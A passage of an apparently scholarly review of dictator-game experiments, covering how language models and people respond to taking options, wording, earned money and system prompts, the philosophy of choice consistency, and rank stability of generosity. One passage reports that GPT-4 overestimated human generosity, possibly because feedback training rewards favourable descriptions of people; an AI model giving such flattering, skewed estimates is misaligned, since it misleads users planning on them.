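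The taking option lowered transfers in seven of the ten models, the same direction as in people, and raised them in none. Ma reports in the results that the option reduced transfers in most models, closely matching people, but in the discussion lists it among the changes to which models responded inconsistently. The counts support the first reading, at least for direction. Ma had a human pattern to compare for twelve factors, and GPT-4o behaved as people do on only two of them, the taking option and the prospect of meeting the recipient.

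Gemma 2 27B is a real exception. Ma kept more than 8,000 of its rounds, enough to detect a drop of two or three percentage points, and found no significant change. When asked to predict people's choices, the model wrongly predicted that they would transfer more if they could take. Qwen 2.5 72B made the same mistake, although its own transfers fell when it could take.

### What the arithmetic check does to the results

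For the models in the lower half of the table, Ma's results cover only the minority of rounds that passed the check, and those rounds were not a random sample. "Feeling" types, whom Gemma 2 9B treated as more generous, should have been half of the personas but made up only 38 percent of that model's kept rounds. When the same model predicted people's choices, only 6 percent of its rounds passed, and the sums in those rounds averaged $38 instead of the expected average of about $55.

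A likely reason is that some choices are easier to calculate. A dictator who transfers nothing ends up with twice the original sum, and the recipient keeps the original sum. An equal split of an odd sum requires decimals. The check may therefore remove generous rounds more often than selfish ones.

Excluding rounds in which a model gets the payments wrong could create a false taking effect. Suppose that in each game a model splits the extra money equally in 60 of 100 rounds and transfers nothing in the other 40. It always gets the payments right when it transfers nothing. When it splits the money, it gets them right half the time in the give game but only a quarter of the time in the take game, where the instructions are longer and involve negative numbers. That leaves 70 rounds of the give game, 30 of them equal splits, for an average transfer of 21 percent. It leaves 55 rounds of the take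 game, 15 of them equal splits, for an average of 14 percent. The taking option would seem to have reduced giving, although the model chose the same way in both games.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction if a model often miscalculates after taking money. Ma could have reported the transfers with and without the check, since a program can calculate the payments from the transfer alone.

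The top three models in the table provide much more reliable evidence, because Ma kept at least 90 percent of their rounds. All three transferred less when they had the option to take and predicted that people would do the same.

### Giving less without taking

Ma plots the effect sizes without giving the numbers, but the averages show that the effect was smaller in two of these three models than in people. In Denmark, the taking option lowered the average transfer by 50 percent of the extra money. Llama 3.1 70B never took anything in a kept round, and its average over both games was 19 percent, so its drop was at most about 39 points, which would mean it transferred nothing in the take game. If GPT-4o gave no more than half on average in the give game, its drop was at most about 6 points.

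The models also lowered their transfers differently from people. Many people took money, and some took all they could. Six of the ten models never took a dollar in any kept round, and GPT-4o never took more than $20. Models might refuse to take because companies train them to be considerate, or because most of their training text presents taking from strangers as wrong. Ma did not test either explanation.

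Llama 3.1 70B therefore transferred less because of options that it did not use. This breaks Sen's consistency condition more clearly than List's data do, because some existing transfer must have become more likely when Ma added new ones. (The 4 percent of rounds that Ma dropped are too few to matter much.)

The change in Llama's transfers also conflicts with Buchanan and Foster's formula for a model's choices, if the score of each option stays fixed. Suppose a model transfers nothing with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.4. Adding a taking option with probability 0.001 lowers these probabilities to 0.5994 and 0.3996, which hardly changes the average transfer. Since Llama's transfers did change, the scores of the old options must have changed when the prompt mentioned taking.

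This fits the norm-based explanation of human giving. But giving a model a new option always means adding new words, in this case a sentence saying that it can "take" money from the other participant. Either the option or the wording could have caused the drop. A control could separate the two by adding a sentence such as "You cannot take money from the other participant". If transfers still fall, the model is reacting to the word rather than the option.

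### Predicting what people give

A model might be able to predict how people respond to an option without responding that way itself. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) tested whether three chatbots could predict people's choices, using the instructions of 108 dictator game conditions from 38 articles, covering experiments in 12 countries. For each condition, they asked the chatbot to imagine 1,000 people in the relevant country and estimate how many would make each choice. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing often misinterpreted the request or kept repeating errors, so the main results are for OpenAI's GPT-4.

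| | What people did | What GPT-4 predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard game, average gift (94 conditions) | 30.6% | 42.4% |
| Gave nothing (41 conditions) | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Gave half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Gave everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |
| Game with a taking option, average transfer (8 conditions) | −16.7% | 17.6% |
| "Boost" or "don't boost", gave the money away | 5% | 36.8% |
| "Steal" or "don't steal", gave the money away | 29.5% | 55% |

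GPT-4 overestimated the average gift in 74 of the 94 standard conditions. It correctly predicted that gifts would cluster at nothing, half and everything, but it predicted too many people giving everything and too few giving nothing or half. By this measure, it underestimated both selfishness and inequality aversion.

GPT-4's predictions did change with the available options. It predicted that 77 percent of people would give something in standard games and 56 percent in games with a taking option, with far fewer equal splits in the latter. But its predicted average fell by only 25 percentage points between the two kinds of game, while the real average fell by 47. It predicted that people with a taking option would be net givers, but they were net takers. Only eight conditions had a taking option, and they also differed from the standard games in other ways, though GPT-4 received the same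 instructions as the people did.

The predictions were less accurate for changes in wording. GPT-4 correctly predicted that "steal" would produce the most generosity of the six verbs that Capraro and Vanzo tested, but it missed other differences, including how little people gave under "boost".

The overestimate may come from the training text, which may describe people as kinder than they are in laboratories. Capraro and colleagues suggest that it could also come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Raters may prefer answers that describe others favorably. Someone who plans a fundraising campaign with a model's help may therefore expect too much money.

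GPT-4 also has some use as a measuring instrument. In Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, the model did not predict choices but rated how positively people would see three acts, on a scale from 1 to 7: keeping everything, giving half and giving everything. The ratings covered 61 conditions from 12 articles. The summary score is

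ΔS = S(half) − S(zero), if giving everything is rated no higher than giving half

ΔS = [S(all) + S(half)]/2 − S(zero), otherwise

If keeping everything scores 3, giving half 6 and giving everything 5, ΔS is 3. If giving everything scores 7 instead, ΔS is 3.5. A higher ΔS should go with more generosity, and across the pooled articles the ratings helped to explain what people did. This gives some support to the idea that people's preferences depend on wording. But GPT-4 read the full instructions before rating each act, so its ratings may also reflect the options and who seemed to own the money. One of the 12 articles was Capraro and Vanzo's, which may have been in GPT-4's training data.

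### Experiments that nobody seems to have run

Ma's two games cover only half of List's design. Apparently no published study has given a model the Take ($1) or Earnings conditions, or run any version of List's experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Ma's study was published in a journal in March 2026, but the models date from 2024. Polachek and colleagues tested ten models, including newer ones, but in their dictator game the models could give but not take.

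No study appears to have tested earned endowments in a dictator game on any language model either. Ma mentions in a survey of the human evidence that entitlement matters, but nobody works for the money in Ma's prompts. Polachek and colleagues mentioned 493 rupees to some models, but this changes how rich the dictator is, not who earned the pot.

Researchers could easily test whether a language model responds to earned money as people do. They could tell it in one condition that it had earned the $40 by sitting an exam, in another that the recipient had, and in a third that the sum was random. In Oxoby and Spraggon's version, human dictators gave nothing when they had earned the money, 64 percent when the recipient had, and 20 percent when the sum was random. A model with a fixed habit of splitting equally would give half in all three conditions. The condition in which the recipient earned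 the money is the most informative, since a model told that it had earned the money could give little merely because the prompt made it play a selfish character.

The researcher could have the model earn its money, rather than only telling it that it has, by first giving it the exam questions and paying it according to its answers, in the same conversation. If the model changes its gifts when told that it has worked, but not when it has done the work, it is responding to a description of work, and the human experiments would be a poor guide to what an AI agent does with money it has earned.

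### Models that have read the experiments

A new model might pass all these tests, giving less when it could take and more when the recipient had earned the money, because it weighs the same considerations as people. It might instead reproduce what it learned from List's paper, and from the hundreds that discuss it, which is that dictators in such games give less. Ma's prompts make this easy because they closely follow the Danish instructions, and some of the models that Cook and colleagues tested recognised even an ordinary dictator game.

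Some evidence suggests that the models were not simply recalling published results. A model that remembered Capraro and Vanzo's numbers would not have predicted 37 percent for "boost" when the published figure was 5 percent. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol found that GPT-4's errors did not depend significantly on how often an article had been cited, or on whether it appeared before or after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021. If GPT-4 had been copying published results, it should have predicted the older and more cited ones better. In Ma's experiment, a model that imitated the Danish results would have taken money, but most models did not.

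A model could still remember that a taking option lowers giving without remembering by how much. That would produce what Ma found, a change in the same direction as in people but of the wrong size and with the wrong kind of choice. Getting the numbers wrong is therefore weak evidence that a model worked out the direction for itself.

A better test would keep the structure of the experiment but change the story and the amounts. For example, two neighbours might each have 37 sacks of grain, and a cooperative might give one of them 37 more, with or without permission to take some of the other's. If the model still gives less when taking is allowed, as it does in the standard game, it is less likely to be reacting to a game it recognises. If it gives less only when the prompt resembles the published instructions, it is probably imitating the literature.

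However, the disguise must not change what is fair, as Cook and colleagues' currency trade may have done. To check this, the researcher would need to run the disguised version on people too, or at least ask raters how appropriate each transfer is, as Krupka and Weber did. Otherwise a change in the model's choices could reflect a different norm as easily as a failure to recognise the game.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by testing models on experiments too recent for them to have read. Abraham and Krčál's study of recipients who can opt out dates from 2026, so a model whose training ended earlier is unlikely to know the results, unless a draft had circulated. But it is uncertain whether opting in weakens the taking effect in people, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with more people before using it to judge a model.

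## Which changes a fair agent may respond to

All the views described so far accept that giving shifts with the situation. They first disagree about whether someone who gives $2 in one version of the game and nothing in another is inconsistent. If she is, her gifts can't come from a single settled concern for fairness. But if the two versions differ in a way that matters, she may have applied the same concern in both.

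### The demand that descriptions not matter

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, hold that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. They call this principle invariance and describe it as so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it.

In one of their experiments, 150 people made two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better either way. When the experimenters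 showed people the combined amounts, everyone chose the better pair. People who learned what they had done were very surprised, which suggests that they saw it as a mistake.

For Tversky and Kahneman, invariance requires the same choice under two descriptions only if the person choosing would, on reflection, see them as the same problem. A dictator should therefore not give more in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin" if she accepts that they are the same currency. Invariance still allows her to respond to a taking option, because nobody would regard a game with that option and a game without it as the same problem. The condition that applies there is property α, tested earlier on List's data, under which adding an option should not make anyone switch between the existing ones.

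### Sen's last apple

Property α comes from Amartya Sen, who later criticized the idea behind it. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses an example from Sen in which a dinner guest sees a single apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Choosing an apple from the larger set but refusing the same apple when it is the only one violates Property α, but her behaviour makes sense because she follows a rule against taking the last apple.

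In the other example, a man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea. If the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, the man would have stayed at home. He doesn't want the cocaine, but the offer would change what he believes about the host, and so what he expects from having tea there.

Each example matches one explanation of List's result. If people weigh money against norms, Ann is like the dinner guest, because the option to take money makes keeping everything a middling act instead of the meanest one. On Bardsley's view, she is more like the man invited to tea, because the options give her a clue to what the experiment is about. In either case, she could switch from giving $2 to giving nothing without making a reasoning error.

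The apple case differs from Ann's because a second apple lets the guest take one and still leave one for someone else. Ben, by contrast, has $5 if Ann gives nothing, whether or not she could have taken some of it. Anyone who thinks the taking option matters to fairness must therefore hold that an act can become better or worse because of what else the person could have done, even if nobody ends up with more or less.

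There is some sense in that position. If a landlord could legally raise the rent by $200 and doesn't, the tenant may feel grateful, whereas the same unchanged rent shows no kindness if the law has frozen it. But a landlord who cared about the tenant's budget would not treat leaving the rent alone as a reason to stop paying for repairs. Ann treats her own restraint that way if she stops giving to Ben because she could have robbed him and didn't.

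### When any behaviour can be made consistent

Bossert and Suzumura show how to check whether a person's choices are consistent when a norm applies. The check first removes from each set of options whatever the norm forbids in that set. The choices are consistent if a single ranking can explain what the person picks from the options that remain.

Suppose a norm requires Ann to give at least $2 in a game where she can only give, and forbids her to take in a game where she can take. If she always picks the permitted transfer that leaves her the most money, she gives $2 in the first game and nothing in the second. Her choices are consistent, though her ranking of the transfers is purely selfish.

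However, Bossert and Suzumura place no limit on what a norm may forbid, except that it must leave at least one option. They make clear that they don't endorse every norm this allows. A norm that forbade everything but the option the person chose would make any behaviour consistent, so the check is informative only if someone has established the norm separately, as Krupka and Weber did by asking raters who had not made the choices.

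In 1991 the philosopher John Broome raised the same problem about transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, though his reasons make sense. The cycle disappears if we treat "staying at home" as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. Maurice then ranks staying at home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward.

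Philosophers call this move reindividuation. The problem is that it can remove the circle from any circular preferences, so the demand for transitivity no longer rules anything out. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of his feelings about each pairing. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are no longer circular. In the same way, someone could defend a dictator who gives more in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin" by saying that giving BTC and giving Bitcoin are different outcomes.

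According to Filipović, Broome replied that two outcomes count as different only if the difference is a good reason to prefer one to the other. Maurice's preferences pass this test if staying at home really would be cowardly, since cowardice makes that outcome worse. Herb's presumably fail, because the name of the other company does not change the return on his Fiat shares.

### What the reply costs

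Broome's principle requires judging which preferences are reasonable. It therefore conflicts with a view, going back to David Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself and reason requires only that preferences be consistent with one another. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, defends a moderate form of Hume's view. He argues that decision theory already assumes a description containing everything that matters to the person, so judging whether that description is legitimate would require a separate theory.

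Filipović objects that the pairing does matter to Herb, so on Mamou's assumption alone Herb's circle would count as rational. But he doesn't think Broome's principle is easy to apply either. If Maurice would merely feel silly watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one, it is hard to say whether that feeling makes staying at home a different outcome. Filipović suspects the answer depends on context, since what people consider cowardly varies.

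In 1996, James Dreier proposed a test of whether preferences are rational that relies on the person's own concerns. As Mamou reports it, we ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home because of how the two are related. His preferences are irrational if he hadn't noticed that they ran in a circle, or had noticed but didn't care about the relation. Mamou and Filipović both find cases that the fuller version of this test gets wrong, and a person can always claim to care. The test is still a useful first check on a dictator's choices. Ann could say that she gave nothing because she had already refrained from taking, but it is hard to imagine her saying that she gave more because the instructions read "BTC".

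So we can't tell from their choices alone whether List's dictators were inconsistent. That also depends on which differences matter to a fair division, which the rival views disagree about.

### Sorting the changes

A fair agent also has to meet a stricter condition than Broome's. Ann can treat Ben differently in two situations and still be fair only if the difference between the situations affects what she owes him. If she values her reputation, she may have good reason to keep more when nobody is watching, but Ben's claim on the money is no weaker then.

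| Change | What differs, apart from the description | Does it justify a different gift? |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator earned the money | Who did the work | Yes, on most views of fairness |
| The dictator may also take | What else she could have done | Disputed |
| "Steal" replaces "give" | Nothing, unless the verb shows whose money it is | Only if it does |
| A list of amounts replaces a free reply | Nothing, if the list includes the amount she would have named | No |
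| "BTC" replaces "Bitcoin" | Nothing | No |

Earned money is the clearest case for giving a different amount, because rewording the game can't change who did the work. A strict egalitarian disagrees, and by her own principle she would be wrong to give less after earning the money in a quiz. People who think work matters must also leave Ben more when he did the work, or they are only using work as an excuse.

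The views disagree most about **the taking option**. Inequality aversion gives a giver no reason to stop giving when taking becomes possible. The norms view does, and Krupka and Weber's raters judged giving nothing to be much less inappropriate when the dictator could also take. Their ratings show that people share this judgement, but not that it is sound. Bardsley's account explains the switch but does not make it fair, because a dictator who follows cues about what the experimenter expects was not responding to Ben's claim even before the taking option was added.

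Whether Ann can fairly stop giving once she is also allowed to take Ben's money depends on why she gave him the $2. If she thought he should have it, the option to take is no reason to withhold it. If she only wanted to avoid the meanest act available, she can stop giving without contradicting herself, but she cared more about her own conduct than about his share. Many of the dictators who took money were consistent even without this defence, because their choices fit a fixed ranking with taking at the top, so consistency alone doesn't show that a dictator is fair.

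Excuses can also produce inconsistent choices. In an example from *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023), a person can keep a gamble for himself or choose a donation. He keeps the gamble if the only donation is riskier, claiming to dislike risk, and he can also keep it if the only donation is safer, claiming to like risk. When both donations are available, neither excuse works, because someone who dislikes risk should choose the safer donation and someone who likes it should choose the riskier one. He may then donate to avoid looking ungenerous. This violates Property α, since he picks a donation from the larger set that he refused when it was the only one. His wish to appear generous explains these choices, but a fair person would not need the excuse.

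It is harder to say whether a fair agent may respond to the verb "steal", because the word may imply that the money belongs to the recipient. If it does, dictators who read "steal" face a different problem from those who read "give", and may reasonably leave more. Otherwise, invariance applies and the shift is a mistake. An experimenter could find out by stating who owns the money in every version and changing only the verb.

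A third possibility is that the word draws attention to a moral reason that was there all along. Capraro and colleagues describe an ultimatum game experiment by Eriksson and colleagues (2017), in which players turned down more offers when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". Both descriptions are true of the same act. The second may remind readers that refusing harms another person, but refusing does the same harm under the first. If the harm is a good reason to accept, it should count under both descriptions, and a person who sees them side by side should settle on one answer. Capraro and colleagues propose that people have preferences over descriptions, in which case the two answers need not conflict. This may well be right as a prediction of what people do. Tversky and Kahneman also accept that people often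 violate invariance, but they still hold that people should obey it.

**The answer format** can change what a fair agent gives if the list leaves out the amount they would have chosen. Someone who would have given $33 has to choose another amount from a list in steps of $5. A list may also make some amounts seem normal, but this doesn't affect what the recipient is owed.

"BTC" and "Bitcoin" are the easiest case, and none of the views gives a reason to treat the two names differently. A utility function over descriptions could fit the result, but it would have the fault Broome pointed out.

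A response to the size of the pot can also fail the test if its pattern is hard to justify. Someone might reasonably share a smaller fraction of a large sum, since each percentage point costs more. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a smaller share of 2,000 rupees than of smaller or larger pots, and it is hard to think of a fairness principle that would single out that amount.

### Instructions to a model

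A system prompt needs separate treatment because it can change the model's job. An employee who hands out an employer's money may give each claimant $50 on Monday and $20 on Tuesday because the employer changed the policy overnight. She isn't being inconsistent, because the money and the decision are her employer's. A model is in much the same position when an operator, the company that builds a product on it, tells it how to divide money. When Llama 3.1 8B gave less under a prompt that described it as selfish, it was doing roughly what the prompt asked, which is different from being swayed by an irrelevant detail.

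But a system prompt can also change a model's gifts without any instruction about sharing. If the DeepSeek prompt that Einwiller and colleagues used contained no such instruction, the increased generosity of some models under it is closer to the "BTC" result than to a change of policy. A fictional biography can have the same effect. A model asked to play an accountant from a small town may reasonably give what it thinks that accountant would give, but a model acting on behalf of a user shouldn't give more because the prompt happens to mention a town.

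The sentence about giving the minimum in Polachek and colleagues' prompt looks like an instruction, but it is advice for someone who wants to leave with as much money as possible, so GPT-4o did not disobey when it gave nearly half. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing. It may have taken the sentence as an order, or it may have adopted the aim of leaving with as much money as possible, and we can't tell which from the gift alone.

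Obedience also has limits, since a decent employee would refuse to cheat claimants out of money they were owed, whatever the new policy said. If a model divides money however its operator asks, its gifts show how well it follows instructions, but not whether it would be fair without them. An evaluator therefore has to test the two separately. To test obedience, the evaluator can phrase one instruction in several ways, such as "split the money evenly" and "give each person the same amount", and check that the model does the same thing each time. To test for irrelevant influences, the evaluator can keep the instruction fixed, or leave it out, and change only names, units or the layout of the answer.

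This is easier with a model than with people, who remember the first version of a game when they play the second. An evaluator can give a model each version in a fresh conversation, then show it both together and ask whether they describe the same choice. This is close to the reflection that Tversky and Kahneman had in mind. If the model divided the money differently in the two versions but answers that they describe the same choice, its gifts are inconsistent by a standard that its own answer supports.

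## Whether the same agents stay generous across situations

A dictator who gives less when she may also take can still be more generous than the others. When List added the option to take, average giving fell sharply, but the people who gave most without it might also have given most, or taken least, with it. His experiment can't show whether they would have, because each dictator played under only one set of rules. Most of the experiments described so far likewise show how a change moves the average, but not whether the same people stay the most generous.

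Rank stability is the degree to which agents who give more than others in one situation also do so in another. When it is high, knowing who gave more in one game helps predict who will give more in the next, even if the amounts change a lot.

### Dispositions and situations

A disposition can produce different behaviour in different situations. A glass is fragile even while it sits unbroken on a shelf, because it would break if dropped. Likewise, Ann's disposition can be to give $2 if she can only give, and nothing if she can also take or if she earned the money.

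Everyone has a disposition under this loose definition, since whatever Ann does in each situation can go on her list. Saying that she has one is informative only if she does the same thing when a situation recurs, or if her list helps predict what she will do in a new one.

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that the evidence for broad traits was weak. The correlation between a person's behaviour in two situations rarely exceeded about 0.30, so one behaviour usually accounted for no more than about 9 percent of the variance in the other. He drew partly on a study from the 1920s in which Hartshorne and May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. The average correlation between the tests was 0.23, so a child who cheated in class was only a little more likely than others to take money.

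The philosopher Gilbert Harman drew a stronger conclusion in 1999, arguing that people habitually attribute behavior to character when the situation produced it, and that ordinary character traits may not exist. One of his examples was an experiment by Darley and Batson (1973), in which seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who had time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 10 percent of those told they were late.

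John Doris took a more moderate position in *Lack of Character* (2002). He rejected generosity as a trait that shows itself wherever generosity is called for, but accepted local traits, which are reliable within narrow conditions. Someone might, for example, reliably share a windfall when an experimenter asks but rarely share anything otherwise. On this view, people's ranking by generosity should stay much the same when they repeat a game but change considerably between the game and everyday life.

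The seminary experiment compared different students, so it supports this position less than it seems to. It shows that being late matters a great deal, but the few late students who stopped may have been the most helpful in any circumstances. The correlations that Mischel collected are direct evidence on this question because they come from observing the same people in different situations.

The psychologist Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are noisy and that averages over many acts are much more stable. If any two acts correlate at r, the correlation between the averages of two sets of k acts is

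kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If single acts correlate at r = 0.23, the averages of two sets of ten acts should correlate at about 0.75. The same children therefore look inconsistent across single tests but fairly consistent across averages. One earlier gift is little help in predicting whether a child will share today, but many observations of that child are a good guide to how they will behave on average.

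### A ranking can hold while the average moves

Suppose four dictators each divide $10 in two frames. The table shows their gifts in the first frame and two invented outcomes for the second.

| Dictator | First frame | Second frame, ranking holds | Second frame, ranking scrambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $5 | $3 | $4 |
| Carl | $4 | $2 | $1 |
| Dora | $2 | $0 | $5 |
| Emil | $1 | −$1 | $2 |
| Mean | $3 | $1 | $3 |

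In the middle column everyone gives $2 less than in the first, which cuts the mean by two-thirds, but Ann still gives the most and Emil the least. In the last column the mean is the same as in the first, so an experimenter who compared only averages would report no framing effect, even though the correlation between people's gifts in those two columns is zero.

To put a number on this, write the gift of agent i in situation s as

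gᵢₛ = μ + aᵢ + fₛ + eᵢₛ

where μ is the overall mean, aᵢ is how much more than average the agent gives, fₛ is how much the situation moves everyone, and eᵢₛ is whatever remains. The share of variance due to agents is

R = Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(e))

R is 1 in the middle column and 0 in the last. When gifts are equally spread out in both situations, R equals the ordinary correlation between the two sets of gifts. The formula leaves out f because a shift shared by all agents doesn't change their ranking. Predicting the amount itself requires adding Var(f) to the denominator, which lowers the middle column's value from 1 to 0.63.

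The remainder e mixes chance with stable differences in how people respond to a situation. If Dora gives $5 every time she meets the second frame, she has a stable disposition that depends on the frame, even though it lowers R. Mischel himself came to think of personality this way. In a study of children at a summer camp, he, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright found that some children reliably became aggressive when peers teased them and others when adults warned them. A researcher can tell such a pattern from chance only by repeating each situation.

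R can measure stability only if agents differ from one another. If all four dictators gave exactly half in both frames, their giving would be perfectly stable, but they could not be ranked and R would be zero divided by zero.

### The same people, weeks and years later

Brosig, Riechmann and Weimann (2007), in *Selfish in the end?*, had the same dictators play the same games three times, four weeks apart. Forty students in Magdeburg began as dictators and 35 completed every session. Both players started each dictator game with 500 cents of laboratory money, about €3.33. In four take games, the dictator could take the recipient's money in steps of 50 cents and gained between 25 and 100 cents for each step. In four give games, the dictator could give money away at similar rates. The students also played two prisoner's dilemmas as second movers. They had new recipients every time, learned nothing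 about anyone else's choices, and collected their money under a double-blind procedure.

| | First session | Four weeks later | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average taken in the take games, out of 500 | 302 | 425 | 496 |
| Dictators who took the maximum in all four take games | 19% | 52% | 86% |
| Dictators who always defected in the prisoner's dilemmas | 53% | 72% | 71% |

(The first row covers the 35 who stayed to the end, and the other two cover everyone present in that session.)

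In the give games, dictators gave almost nothing from the start. Inequality aversion predicts this, since a gift would have left them with less than the recipient. In the take games, 28 of 35 dictators never reduced what they took from one session to the next. Only seven made the same choices in all four take games in every session, and all seven took the maximum.

The amounts alone don't show whether the dictators who were more generous in the first session were still more generous than the others in the second. By the third, nearly everyone had reached the limit, so there was hardly any ranking left. This is stronger evidence against a generous disposition than a drop shared by everyone would be, because a gift in the first session would have barely helped predict who would leave money eight weeks later.

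Brosig and colleagues also ran the test that Fehr and Schmidt had recommended, using a person's β from one game to predict their choices in another. For example, a dictator with β = 0.4 should take nothing in the game where taking 50 brings only 25, and take everything in the other three. In one prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner has cooperated chooses between 500 each and 700 for himself with 100 for the partner. The same dictator should cooperate there, because the unequal outcome is worth 700 − 0.4 × 600 = 460 to him, less than the 500 from cooperating. In the other prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives him 900, which is worth 900 − 0.4 × 800 = 580 to him, so he should defect.

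In the first session, about 10 percent of the dictators made choices that fit a single β, the strength of their inequality aversion, across all ten games. Almost all of them were purely selfish (β = 0), so allowing for inequality aversion explained the choices of almost no one else. A looser standard of altruism, which mainly requires that dictators take no more when taking becomes less profitable, fit 45 percent. Consistency rose to about 60 percent by the third session, mostly because more people were consistently selfish.

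Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann (2017) analyzed the same experiment more fully in *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games* and offered two explanations. One is that demand effects wear off. Students learn by experience that their choices really are anonymous and have no consequences, so they stop giving what they thought the experimenter wanted. The other is moral licensing, in which people who have behaved well feel free to behave selfishly afterwards. Licensing usually comes with a wish to make amends after behaving badly, so the dictators who took so much in the second session should have left more in the third. They took more instead, so fading demand effects seem the better explanation.

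Levitt and List would also expect this decline if moral concern stays constant but the sense of being watched fades. An experimenter could have tested this by adding an observer to a fourth session. If the people who started giving again were those who gave in the first session, that would suggest their concern for others had persisted.

The experiment was small, every student played the games in the same order, and in the third session they learned at the start which games they would play. But other researchers have found similar declines. Brosig-Koch and colleagues describe an experiment in which 129 economics students played a dictator game twice, seven months apart, and gave much less the second time. Sass and Weimann (2011) repeated a public good experiment and found that people who had at first contributed when others did became free riders. However, Brosig-Koch and colleagues also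 report a later study of one-shot public good games, with the same repeated-session design, in which average contributions stayed about the same.

Studies that compare individuals give more support for stable dispositions. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) collected thousands of decisions from more than 1,400 people online. People who gave more in one cooperative game, such as the dictator game, also tended to give more in others, and choices made about four months apart were correlated. The researchers called this tendency a "cooperative phenotype". Willingness to punish people who behave unfairly varied separately from it.

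Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, had students in Zurich make over a hundred choices between two divisions of money and repeat the task three months later. A statistical model sorted the students into three types: strongly altruistic, moderately altruistic, and averse to being behind. The types were stable over the three months. A person's type also predicted their choices in other games almost as well as parameters estimated for that person alone. Because each person made so many choices, much of the noise found in a single gift averages out, as Epstein's formula implies.

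The longest record comes from Vietnam, where Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam (2014), in *Social preferences are stable over long periods of time*, observed the same villagers at four points between 2005 and 2011. Some observations were of real contributions, such as money and labour for building a bridge, and others came from experiments. People's contributions on the different occasions were strongly and positively correlated, with or without adjustment for other characteristics. Carlsson and colleagues argue that moral licensing is unlikely to have affected the results, because the events were so far apart.

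These contributions are probably more stable than dictator gifts, because villagers who help to pay for a bridge will use it and their neighbours can see who helped. Someone whose standing in the village made it hard to refuse in 2005 probably faced the same pressure in 2011. Some of the persistence may therefore come from the villagers' circumstances, and adjusting for measured characteristics removes only part of that effect.

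*On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2019) tested whether games predict behaviour outside the laboratory. The same people played several games, including the dictator game, and then met staged situations in which somebody asked them for a donation or for help. They also reported how they had behaved in the past. The games explained both the staged and the reported behaviour poorly. This agrees with the results from the Tsimane in Bolivia, and both findings fit Doris's local traits better than a general trait of generosity.

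However, each staged request was a single act. If single acts correlate at about 0.2, as Mischel's evidence suggests, even a real trait would predict them only weakly. A fairer test would average many everyday acts per person, as Bruhin and colleagues did with choices in the laboratory. Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports stable differences in how people play economic games over a few months, although people became more selfish in some repeated experiments. It gives little reason to expect one dictator gift to identify people who are generous elsewhere.

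### What counts as the agent

It is obvious whose gifts to compare when the agents are people, but with a language model the agent could be the weights (the numbers set in training, which stay fixed afterwards), the weights together with a system prompt, or a persona that the prompt describes.

The choice of what counts as the agent determines where a difference in giving enters the formula for R. Einwiller and colleagues found that the DeepSeek system prompt made Gemini 2.0 Flash much more generous. If the agent is Gemini's weights, this is a change in one agent's behaviour between situations, and it may lower R. If the agent is Gemini with a particular system prompt, then Gemini with the DeepSeek prompt and Gemini with a one-line prompt are two agents, and the gap between them adds to Var(a). A company choosing a model to build on should want the first calculation. The second is more useful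 to customers of the finished product, who use the model only with its system prompt.

Einwiller and colleagues plotted the spread of each model's gifts but didn't compare the models' rankings across conditions, though their data would allow it.

No published study appears to have computed rank stability for dictator giving in language models, but two studies described earlier report enough averages for a rough estimate. Polachek and colleagues report average gifts for ten models and five pot sizes, and a standard analysis of variance on those averages gives R = 0.84. The models differed so much that changing the pot size rarely reversed their order.

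But this figure depends heavily on the models at the extremes. Without the two that gave about half at every stake and the three that gave the least, R for the remaining five is only 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the largest share of the ten models at 20 rupees but the fifth largest at 2,000.

The other estimate, R = 0.66, comes from the earlier table of Cook and colleagues' results for eight models in three roles. Changing the role therefore seems to change the models' ranking more than changing the stakes does, though the two studies tested different models with different prompts. Neither estimate covers a taking option or earned money, which change human giving most.

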